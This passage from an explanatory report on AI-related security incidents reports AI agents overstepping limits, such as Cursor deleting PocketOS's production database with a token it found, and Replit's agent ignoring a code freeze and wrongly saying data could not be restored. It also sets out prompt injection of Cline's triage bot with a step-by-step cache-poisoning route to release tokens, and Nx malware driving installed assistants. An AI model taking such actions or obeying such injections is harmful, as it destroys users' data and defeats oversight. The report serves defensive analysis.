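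By choosing "Allow All", the employee granted every permission the app requested, but only for the employee's own account. These were delegated permissions, so the app could reach only what the employee could. This employee had broad access, however. An employee's account contains files shared by colleagues and messages from other company systems, and this one also provided a way into Vercel's internal environment.

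The list of permissions is not public. According to Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai also had a browser extension that requested separate permission to read a user's Drive files. Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March, more than three weeks before Vercel's disclosure. Another security company, OX Security, believes that the employee connected the account through this extension.

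### How long the access lasts

A Google access token usually works for about an hour, but an app can hold a second token, which Google calls a refresh token, to renew it. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector also has a second token for this purpose.

A refresh token normally has no fixed end date. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists the main things that end one, including six months without use, the user revoking it, and a password change if the token covers Gmail. An app that uses its token regularly can therefore keep its access for years, and a thief who keeps using a stolen copy presumably can too.

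Changing a password cancels some of these tokens, although Trend Micro warns that they survive the change. Under the policy in Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels the tokens of most apps that can read the user's mail, but not tokens that cover only files or a calendar. An employee who changes the password after a strange alert may therefore shut a thief out of the mailbox but not out of the shared drive.

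Push Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, thinks the Vercel employee probably tried the Office Suite once and forgot about it. This is a guess, and the six-month rule limits how long the token could have gone unused. The token was at most about nine months old when the attacker took it, so either the employee signed up in the autumn of 2025 or later, or something used the token after the employee signed up. The app may have used it in the background without the employee opening the app again.

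Shutting down Context.ai's servers in March would not have cancelled a token that the attacker had already copied. Someone had to revoke it, but Context.ai and Vercel, which were best placed to do so, did not know it had been stolen. Context.ai's investigation had overlooked the theft, and Vercel had no business relationship with Context.ai, so it would not have been on a list of customers to warn.

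### Who can see the grant, and who can block it

An administrator can see a list of the outside apps that staff have connected, with the number of users and the Google services that each app requests. Details typically appear 24 to 48 hours after the employee consents. By then the app already has its token, so the list can help administrators find bad grants of access but not prevent them.

To prevent them, an administrator has to change what happens when staff try an app that nobody has reviewed. Google offers three settings:

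- Staff can connect any outside app. This is the default.
- Staff can connect only apps that ask for a name, an email address and a profile picture.
- Staff cannot connect any outside app until an administrator has configured access for it.

The administrator can also restrict only the riskiest permissions for Gmail, Drive and Chat, such as sending mail or deleting files, and leave harmless ones open. When an administrator restricts a whole service, Google revokes the existing tokens of apps that the company has not marked as trusted, which ends access granted earlier.

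Push Security and Averlon both argue that blocking unapproved apps would have prevented the breach. Both sell security products, but the setting they recommend comes with Workspace, and it would have stopped this grant at the consent screen. It might only have delayed the grant, though, because staff can ask for a blocked app if the company allows requests. Administrators who looked at Context.ai in the summer of 2025 would have found a new AI company with no known breach, and many would have approved it. The main benefit of a review is that the administrator can approve the app for specified data only, which limits what a thief can reach with the token.

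### Why "sensitive" variables were protected

A website usually needs secrets to run, such as the password to its database or the key to a payment service. Programmers avoid writing these into the code, where everyone who works on it could read them. Instead, they store them with the hosting company as environment variables, which the host supplies to the program.

At the time of the breach, Vercel encrypted all variables and let customers mark some as "sensitive". Its systems would decrypt an ordinary variable for anyone with access to the project, so a developer could check the value later. As Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* explains, they would decrypt a sensitive variable only during a build, the step that turns a customer's code into a running site. A developer could replace a sensitive value but not view it again.

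An attacker inside Vercel's systems could therefore obtain the ordinary variables in readable form through a function intended for that purpose. Encrypting stored data protects against someone who copies the disk, but does very little against someone the system treats as an authorised user. Trend Micro, citing Rauch, states that the ordinary variables were not encrypted in storage, but SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* (2026) quotes Rauch as writing that Vercel stores all of them "fully encrypted at rest". Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive values.

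Vercel's bulletin describes the stolen variables as "non-sensitive", which is misleading. Even a database password counted as non-sensitive by default, unless the developer who saved it had marked it as sensitive. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database passwords among these variables as potentially exposed.

On 20 April Vercel announced that new variables would be sensitive by default. Existing variables did not change, and according to Vercel's teaching material, developers have to delete and recreate them to protect them. Vercel has since replaced the sensitive setting with a choice between "Config", which stays readable, and "Secret", which does not. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* also announces the end of a policy that let teams force every new variable to be sensitive. Asking for a choice each time is better than a switch that people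 overlook, but a hurried developer can still choose wrongly, and teams can no longer prevent this with a policy.

A customer's program must be able to read even a Secret, so anyone who can change the program can make it print the value. Vercel advised customers to check their recent deployments for anything unexpected.

### What the attacker got

Vercel has never said how many customers the attack affected. It first reported a "limited subset", then found a small number of additional accounts after searching its logs more widely. The same search also found signs of unrelated break-ins to some customer accounts, which Vercel believes did not begin on its systems. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after the disclosure. Vercel warned that the theft potentially affected hundreds of Context.ai's other users, at many organisations.

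Affected customers had to replace every exposed secret. Closing their Vercel accounts was not enough, because a stolen database password would still open the database. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500 to check. Trend Micro does not explain the basis for the estimate.

One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he said he had stored only at Vercel. OpenAI usually sends such warnings when a key appears somewhere public. If he is right, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before Vercel told anyone. This is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew a key had been stolen.

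On 19 April, someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered what they said was Vercel's data on a hacking forum for $2 million. The seller claimed to have source code, databases, access keys and employee accounts. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It's Not Involved* (2026) reports that Vercel had not verified the claims, that the group denied involvement, and that the post later disappeared. An analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor. Reports disagree on whether the $2 million was a price for buyers or a ransom for Vercel, and none shows that anybody paid it.

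The seller claimed the data could lead to the largest ever supply-chain attack, a type of attack that spreads through software other companies build on. Vercel maintains Next.js, a website-building toolkit that developers download more than nine million times a week, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*. A tampered version of Next.js would have done far more damage than the stolen variables. Vercel checked its published packages with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies and found no tampering.

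### No prompt to filter

Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, because they moved so fast and knew Vercel's systems so well. Speed is weak evidence for that, since an ordinary script can also run through thousands of variables quickly. Vercel has published nothing that would show which the attackers used.

On the victim's side, the model played no part in the theft. The EchoLeak attack had to get its instructions past Microsoft's classifier and its data past a list of permitted domains. The Vercel attacker did not need to go through the assistant, so there was no planted text for a classifier to find, and an assistant that asks its user before every risky action would not have asked. The theft would have happened the same way even if Context.ai had built its product on a model immune to prompt injection.

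Whether this counts as an AI incident is debatable. "None of this required a novel AI attack technique," Blasco wrote in his analysis, and he named earlier thefts of the same kind from the software companies Salesloft and Gainsight. A calendar app with the same permissions could have lost the same token, but such an app rarely needs access to someone's files and mail, while an agent that works across all of a user's applications does. The Hacker News also quotes Blasco's complaint that the companies collecting these broad permissions are usually young and lack mature security programmes.

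Companies that buy from an AI supplier under contract can be exposed too. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (Marc David, 2026) describes the effects on three companies that had given Fireworks data or keys. At Uber, the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Notion found that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appearing in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons.

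## Cline: an AI assistant tricked into helping spread unwanted software

In February 2026 an attacker published an altered version of Cline, a free AI assistant that writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The altered version installed a second program that users had not asked for. The attacker used a stolen token, most likely obtained by tricking another AI assistant, a bot that Cline's maker used to sort bug reports. At Cline, unlike at Vercel, a model ran the attacker's first commands.

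### The bot that read strangers' bug reports

Cline is developed by a start-up of the same name in public on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025, the company added a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to save its developers time by reading each new report and writing a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), a report from any GitHub user could trigger the bot, which could run commands on the machine where it worked.

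That machine belonged to GitHub Actions, a service that automates jobs such as testing code and publishing new releases. GitHub runs each job on a temporary computer, which it discards afterwards.

In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan showed how a stranger could take control of the bot. Cline's software copied the title of each bug report straight into the bot's instructions, so a title could carry a prompt injection. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project, using a title that presented installing a certain package as a routine step. The bot, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every test, though Khan doesn't say how many he ran. A package can contain a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run before the model could examine it.

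The company behind Cline wrote that letting a model run commands while it reads text from the public is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A shell is the program that carries out typed commands.

### How a sorting bot could reach the release keys

The bot's permissions looked modest. It could read Cline's code, which was already public, and write on bug reports, but it could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Anyone checking the bot against Willison's lethal trifecta would have found very little private data for it to leak.

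The link to the release process was a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't have to download them again. An attack through the cache would go like this:

1. The attacker files a bug report with planted instructions, and the bot runs the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the cache with junk. GitHub allows each project 10 gigabytes, and when the cache is over the limit it deletes the files that have gone unused the longest. The genuine files disappear.
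3. The code stores altered files under the names of the genuine ones.
4. At about 2 am UTC, a separate job builds and publishes the "nightly" version of Cline, a test version for people who want the newest changes. It fetches the altered files from the cache and runs them.
5. The nightly job holds the tokens for publishing Cline, and the attacker's code sends them out.

The second step is needed because a job can't overwrite a file that is already in the cache. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared out an overfull cache only once a day, which made this kind of attack much harder. On 20 November it began clearing out a cache as soon as it became overfull, and Cline added its bot a month later.

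Willison (2026) attributes the link to both jobs using the same name for their stored files. Khan describes a wider problem, which is that GitHub lets any job on a project's main branch read and write the shared cache under any name, even if the job has no use for a cache. Different names would therefore not have protected Cline. A list of the bot's permissions would not have revealed the problem either, because any job that runs gets access to the cache.

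Cline protected its full releases by not using the cache for them and requiring a developer to approve each one. But the tokens in the nightly job could publish full releases too. The two stores that carry Cline's extension for code editors tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the public store from which programmers download JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and full releases. Someone with the token could publish from any computer, bypassing Cline's approval step.

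### The warnings, and a token that stayed valid

Khan found the flaw in late December and spent more than five weeks trying to tell Cline about it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **21 December 2025** | Cline adds the bot |
| **1 January 2026** | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| **8 January** | Khan emails a Cline developer |
| **18 January** | Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X |
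| **28 January** | An unknown account files a bug report with planted instructions |
| **31 January to 3 February** | Cline's nightly job fails in an unusual way |
| **7 February** | Khan sends a last email and gets a ticket number |
| **9 February** | Khan publishes; Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| **10 February** | An anonymous sender tells Khan they hold working tokens, and Khan informs Cline |
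| **11 February** | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every token |
| **17 February** | The altered version of Cline appears on npm |

Another researcher had tried to alert Cline through its Discord chat. Cline advertised that it complied with SOC 2, a common standard for security audits, and Khan remarks that one might expect such a company to read its security inbox. Cline later admitted that its response time was "unacceptable".

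The attacker had the idea before Khan's article appeared. Michael Bargury, of the AI security company Zenity, searched public archives of GitHub activity, and in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) he traced the attack to a bug report filed twelve days before the article. Whoever filed it used an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation service, then closed the report after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". Khan had privately warned Cline almost four weeks earlier, which gave the company more than enough time to switch off the bot.

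The attacker did learn from Khan, however. The planted text copied tests that Khan had run on 2 January in his public copy of the project. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan's statement that he never tested on Cline's own project and that "a different actor" found his tests and used them. Leaving the tests visible while waiting for Cline to answer was a mistake. The attack might have happened anyway, because the flaw built on PromptPwnd, a pattern of faulty bot settings that the company Aikido Security had already made public (The Hacker News, 2026).

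Nobody has proved every link between the planted text and the stolen token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed, and Cline's post-mortem describes the flaw but doesn't say that the company traced the theft to it. There is still good evidence for the connection. Somebody sent the bot an instruction that would have started the attack, and the nightly failures a few days later showed signs of Cacheract, a cache-tampering tool that Khan had written and released.

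Bargury dates the token theft to the bug report, which looks slightly too early. The report arrived at 3:51 am UTC, nearly two hours after that night's scheduled build, so the attacker could not have stolen the tokens this way until the next night.

After Khan published, Cline replaced the tokens for the two editor stores but deleted the wrong token for npm. The company checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the one Cline should have deleted. The anonymous message of 10 February gave Cline a second chance to find the mistake, but the company replied that none of the old tokens worked any more. Trying the old npm token would have shown within a minute that it still worked, and Cline now requires a test of that kind.

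Cline may not have needed the token for its main releases. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier releases had used "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a package directly from the project's automated build without a permanent token. The altered version came from an ordinary user account. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, which sells software for spotting such releases, noticed the difference within 14 minutes. But npm still accepted tokens alongside the safer method, so anyone with the token could still publish a release. Cline has since disabled publishing by token and now publishes only through its automated builds.

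### Eight hours and about 4,000 downloads

The altered release, version 2.3.0, went up on npm at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and put a warning on the altered one at 11:30 am, about eight hours after it went up.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, about as many as one would expect in eight hours on an ordinary day. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) cites an estimate of 90,000 downloads a week, or around 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably smaller, because automated build machines also download packages, sometimes many times a day. Microsoft, quoted in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations of the added program that day.

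Only the command-line version of Cline was affected. Most people use Cline as an extension inside a code editor, and shortly before the attack the company had celebrated five million installations. Many editors update their extensions automatically. The anonymous sender claimed to have a token for one of the extension stores as well. If that was true, a stranger could have sent code to far more computers for a week or more before 9 February. Cline compared every release from the period with its own records and found none that it had not made.

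### Whether it was malware

The altered release differed from the previous one in a single file, where the attacker had changed the version number and added one instruction to install the latest version of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate and very popular open-source AI agent. It runs on the user's computer, can use the command line and read the whole disk, and receives instructions through chat services. Beauceron Security's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* lists WhatsApp, Slack and Teams among these services.

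Cline says that "no malicious code was delivered", and its official advisory rates the severity as low. The advisory is copied in *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. A second OSV entry for the same release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), is titled "Malicious code in cline".

Many programmers install OpenClaw on purpose, and it isn't malware in the ordinary sense. But those programmers choose what to connect it to and how far to trust it, while Cline's users had no such choice. Likhith warns that OpenClaw can read stored passwords and keys, and that its background service survives a restart and keeps running after the user has removed Cline. He also mentions a serious flaw that let outsiders take control of OpenClaw, but this is less of a concern because the flaw was in older versions and the altered Cline release fetched the newest one.

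There are no reports of anyone using these unrequested copies to get into a computer. Cline makes the stronger claim that nobody accessed or stole user data. The company can't see its users' machines, so this claim is based on the contents of the package, which included nothing to collect data. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also describes the overall impact as low.

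OpenClaw is therefore better described as "unwanted software" in this case. But somebody used a stolen token to make thousands of computers install it without their owners' consent, which would be hostile even if the program were harmless. Bargury suspects a bug-bounty hunter, a person who looks for flaws in return for rewards, because the same account had just been probing a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for such people. That would explain why the payload was mild, but the release would still not be an authorised test, since neither Cline nor the people who downloaded it had agreed to one.

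The low severity rating is based on what the attacker chose to do. Bargury objects that the incident is "as high as it gets", judging it by the harm that was possible. SafeDep points out that the same added instruction could have installed a program that steals passwords. Bargury's measure is more useful to a company deciding how fast to react to a release like this, because in the first hours nobody knows what the added program will do.

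Cline responded by removing its AI sorting bots altogether. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and will not run commands. It also stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing tokens.

### Amazon Q: destructive instructions inside the assistant

Seven months earlier, an attacker had changed Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant made by a much larger company. Programmers can add it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The extension had nearly a million installations, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025).

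On 13 July 2025 a hacker added text to the extension's public code that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then included the text in version 1.84.0. The planted instruction arrived as part of the assistant's own software, so the assistant did not have to come across it in an email or a bug report.

The hacker told 404 Media that all it took was a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Amazon explained that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), automatically built proposed changes, including those from strangers. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), the attacker's proposal copied an access token out of the build machine's memory. The token had wider permissions than the build needed, as AWS admits in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension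 for Visual Studio Code* (2025), so the attacker could use it to write to the project directly.

The planted code never ran, which AWS attributes to a syntax error. The hacker, in comments that SC Media repeated, described the code as "designed to be defective", a warning meant to expose Amazon's "security theater". Both accounts may be true, but only the hacker knows whether the error was deliberate. AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. It withdrew the affected version and told everyone who had it to update.

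The attacker got in without a model's help, unlike the attacker at Cline. The attacker planned to use the model for the last step, in which the assistant on a programmer's computer would have done the deleting.

Amazon Q later had a different kind of flaw. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that a malicious project could run commands as soon as a programmer opened it and confirmed that they trusted it.

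### Nx: malware that gave orders to installed assistants

The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, did far more damage than the other two. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the company's account. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered Nx packages on npm, where the tool had about six million installations a week. The packages stayed up for around four hours. They searched each computer for passwords, keys and tokens, and posted any they found publicly on the victim's own GitHub account.

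The attacker got into Nx in much the same way as at Cline, but this step involved no AI. Nx had an automated job that checked the titles of proposed changes. The attacker put commands in a title, and the job ran them. Nx's developers had heard about the flaw beforehand but had not seen how it could expose anything because, according to the official advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, the job "did not have access to any secrets". But it had permission to start other jobs, and one of those held the npm token.

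The Nx developers had also removed the faulty job from their main branch before the attack, but they believe the attacker used an old branch that still contained it. Like Cline with its npm token, they had made the right fix but missed a copy. Nx also had regular SOC 2 audits. Xebia found a marker in the faulty job suggesting that it was written with Claude Code, and human reviewers had approved it.

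The malware checked whether Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q was installed for command-line use on the victim's computer. If so, it started the assistant with approval prompts switched off and told it to list files worth stealing. Two security companies later examined the leaked data to see how well this had worked.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims with an AI assistant installed** | About half | 33% |
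| **How often the assistant did what the malware wanted** | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems (26%) |

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025) used different samples and definitions of success. Wiz counted cases in which data got out, while GitGuardian counted systems on which the assistant wrote the list. Both companies sell security products and may benefit from fear of AI malware, but a failure rate of about three in four does little to encourage that fear.

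Some of the failures were refusals, and Claude turned down almost a quarter of the requests that Wiz examined. The attackers reworded their instructions twice during the attack, and one version's claim that the assistant was doing authorised security testing seems to have made refusals more likely. Many failures had more ordinary causes. Some users had run out of credit with the AI company. Gemini's default settings often restricted it to one folder, and other assistants searched only Nx's own files and sent off about 15 harmless ones.

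The malware's ordinary code was much better at stealing secrets than the AI assistants were. Wiz reports more than 2,000 leaked secrets in all, but fewer than 100 valid ones among the 20,000 files that the assistants helped pick out. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private projects public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these projects, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

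Attackers have since also used AI to find faulty automated jobs. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign against projects whose jobs processed text from strangers unsafely. The campaign ran its own code in more than half of the projects it targeted.

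## PocketOS: a production database deleted by a coding assistant

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding assistant deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The assistant was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job, and no attacker was involved.

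Most of the evidence comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, after contacting lawyers. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway agree on nearly everything the assistant did but disagree about how much Railway was to blame.

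### One request

The assistant was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes away from real customers, when it found a login credential that did not match. Crane writes that the assistant, without asking, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, roughly a disk that Railway rents to its customers.

Deleting a volume required an access token. The assistant searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent a single request, with the token attached, to Railway's API, which lets other programs give Railway commands. Railway's system accepted the token and at once deleted the volume, which contained both the live database and PocketOS's backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

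Retellings have introduced some errors. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the assistant using a Railway token, but some retellings say it used a key for Amazon's cloud. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the correct date.

### The assistant's part

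The assistant deleted a Railway volume without being asked to and without checking what it was. Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings, and Cursor adds its own. One of these rules, as the assistant later quoted it, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is the program that keeps the history of a project's code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it, although a human programmer would surely have understood the intention.

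Better wording might not have helped much, because a rule like this is just more text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model checked the request against it. Crane accurately calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

Cursor also advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. It is unclear why they did not stop this one. The command was an ordinary web request, and coding assistants send many of those for harmless reasons, so a filter may not have been able to tell that this one was destructive. Crane also points to another case, in which an agent deleted files after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." In December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in the mode that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything.

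### A token for domain names

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes, and says he would never have stored it if he had. He writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that users had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions.

Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup pages did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

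Both can be right, because Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict which actions it can perform there. A token limited to staging could not have touched the live database. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live services, and Abdelwahab does not say that a project token with access to those services could not have deleted the volume next to them.

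Hackread quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asking why anyone "gave an AI agent production credentials without a circuit breaker". PocketOS had done so unknowingly, by leaving a token in a file that the assistant could read. A list of the tools that PocketOS had connected to the assistant would have shown no way to delete the live database, just as the permissions of Cline's sorting bot did not show that it could reach Cline's release tokens. A coding assistant that can search a disk and run commands can effectively do anything that the usable credentials on that disk allow.

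### No confirmation, and backups in the same place

On Railway's website, a person who deletes a volume has to confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to reverse it. The same command sent through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API carrying out their commands. That design was reasonable when the commands came from scripts that somebody had written and tested, since a script sends only the deletion commands its author wrote into it.

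Crane complains that Railway did not require the user to type "DELETE". An assistant that could find a token and write the request could probably have typed the word too. Crane seems to recognize this, because he also demands a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email.

The backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume they were supposed to protect. Its documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". An older copy on the same volume can still restore data spoiled by a bad update, but it is useless when the whole volume is lost. Crane's argument that such copies protect against none of the failures that matter therefore goes slightly too far.

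PocketOS could have read the warning, however, and the newest copy it could restore by itself was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with important work. Crane puts more blame on Railway than on Cursor. He has a good case, since the assistant's mistake became a disaster only because of how the storage worked. If the API had delayed the deletion by two days, or if a backup from the night before had been on another system, PocketOS would have lost an hour or two to the same wrong guess.

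### The weekend, and the copy nobody could see

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental offices to pick up cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, which had none of the bookings or new accounts made since January. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

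Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" of customers' data at a separate site, in case of fire or broken hardware, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable on screen, so Crane had good reason to think they were lost. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says that Railway restored the data in about an hour, while Computing says the recovery took two days. Most likely, the restoration took an hour, but PocketOS waited most of two days for it to begin.

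Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS got everything back. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera, says some recent data was permanently lost. Railway's Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway has an interest in saying so, but its account is more likely to be right, because it restored the data itself and the claim of permanent loss matches what Crane feared before the data came back.

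Railway then changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the user sungkhum asked what the company would do, and the reply confirmed the 48-hour delay. Another participant still wanted tokens with narrower permissions.

The delay is a good remedy for this kind of accident because someone only has to notice the damage in time, rather than recognise a bad command before it runs. PocketOS noticed within minutes. The delay would help less with an archive that the accounts department opens once a quarter, because the delay could end before anyone noticed the damage.

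Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives an assistant a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that are never saved to disk. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the PocketOS assistant called the API directly with a token it had found, and an assistant connected to the MCP server could do the same if a file still contained an old token. Crane spends much of his post attacking the MCP server, which was not involved in the deletion.

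### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the assistant why it had deleted the database. The reply opened with one of the assistant's rules, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued, "and that's exactly what I did." The assistant said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and most press coverage repeated it.

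When Crane asked his question, the model's input presumably included the safety rules, the record of the commands and the question. Anyone given the same material and asked to write an apology could have written much the same reply. The model could have written it without drawing on whatever led it to request the deletion, and nothing in the reply shows otherwise. Any notes the assistant wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence of why it did so, though not conclusive, and Crane did not publish any.

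Some of the assistant's confession can be checked against the record of commands, which would show whether it opened Railway's documentation or asked for permission. The claim that it "guessed" the deletion would be confined to staging can't be confirmed this way, because it concerns what the assistant assumed.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Abdelwahab suggests that agents often don't distinguish in practice between staging and production. Halamish and Tokarev think the quickest way to finish the task happened to involve deleting the data. Clearer labels on the live volume might help prevent a repeat if the assistant had misjudged which volume it was deleting, but not if it had disregarded the labels.

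The confession also seems to overstate the offence. In it, the assistant admits breaking the rule about git commands, but that rule did not mention storage volumes. If a model readily agrees with accusations, its confession may overstate or understate what it did.

A similar confession had made headlines nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service on which an AI agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When asked about the deletion, the agent generated a reply that called it a "catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed it to panic after its queries came back empty. A person might explain such a mistake that way, but an engineer can learn nothing about the software from that explanation. Lemkin later said that the agent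 had also told him the data could not be rolled back, and that the rollback worked when he tried it. The agent's error about a fact he could test is a reason to doubt its explanation for the deletion.

### Instructions that did not hold

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent was to change nothing without approval. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database throughout.

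In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar problem with her email. She had asked OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed, to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for her approval. It began emptying the inbox instead, and she said she had to run to her computer to stop it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room and dropped her instruction to wait.

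If she is right, the instruction was no longer in the model's input, so the model did not override it. The condensing would not have affected a permission setting in the mail service. At PocketOS, the rules were apparently still in the input, since the assistant quoted them afterwards, but it deleted the database anyway.

### 48,000 files, and a bug

The deletion that a programmer reported in September 2026 was more like an ordinary programming error. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only first-hand source is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the details are hard to verify.

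The agent was repairing software for analysing old stock-options data, and most of the job went well. One step was to rebuild a testing environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the testing folder contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live files and deleted those too. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the mistake to a clean-up script the agent had written.

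A human programmer could have written the same faulty script. The agent was supposed to delete something, but it deleted far too much. A rule against deleting anything without permission might not have helped, because a user who had asked for a new testing environment would probably have approved deleting the old one.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git data, so the programmer could not recover earlier versions of the files. Git stores that history only on the programmer's own computer unless someone copies it elsewhere, and readers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. Like PocketOS, the programmer had kept the backup where the same command could destroy it, but PocketOS could turn to another copy kept by its hosting company and the programmer could not.

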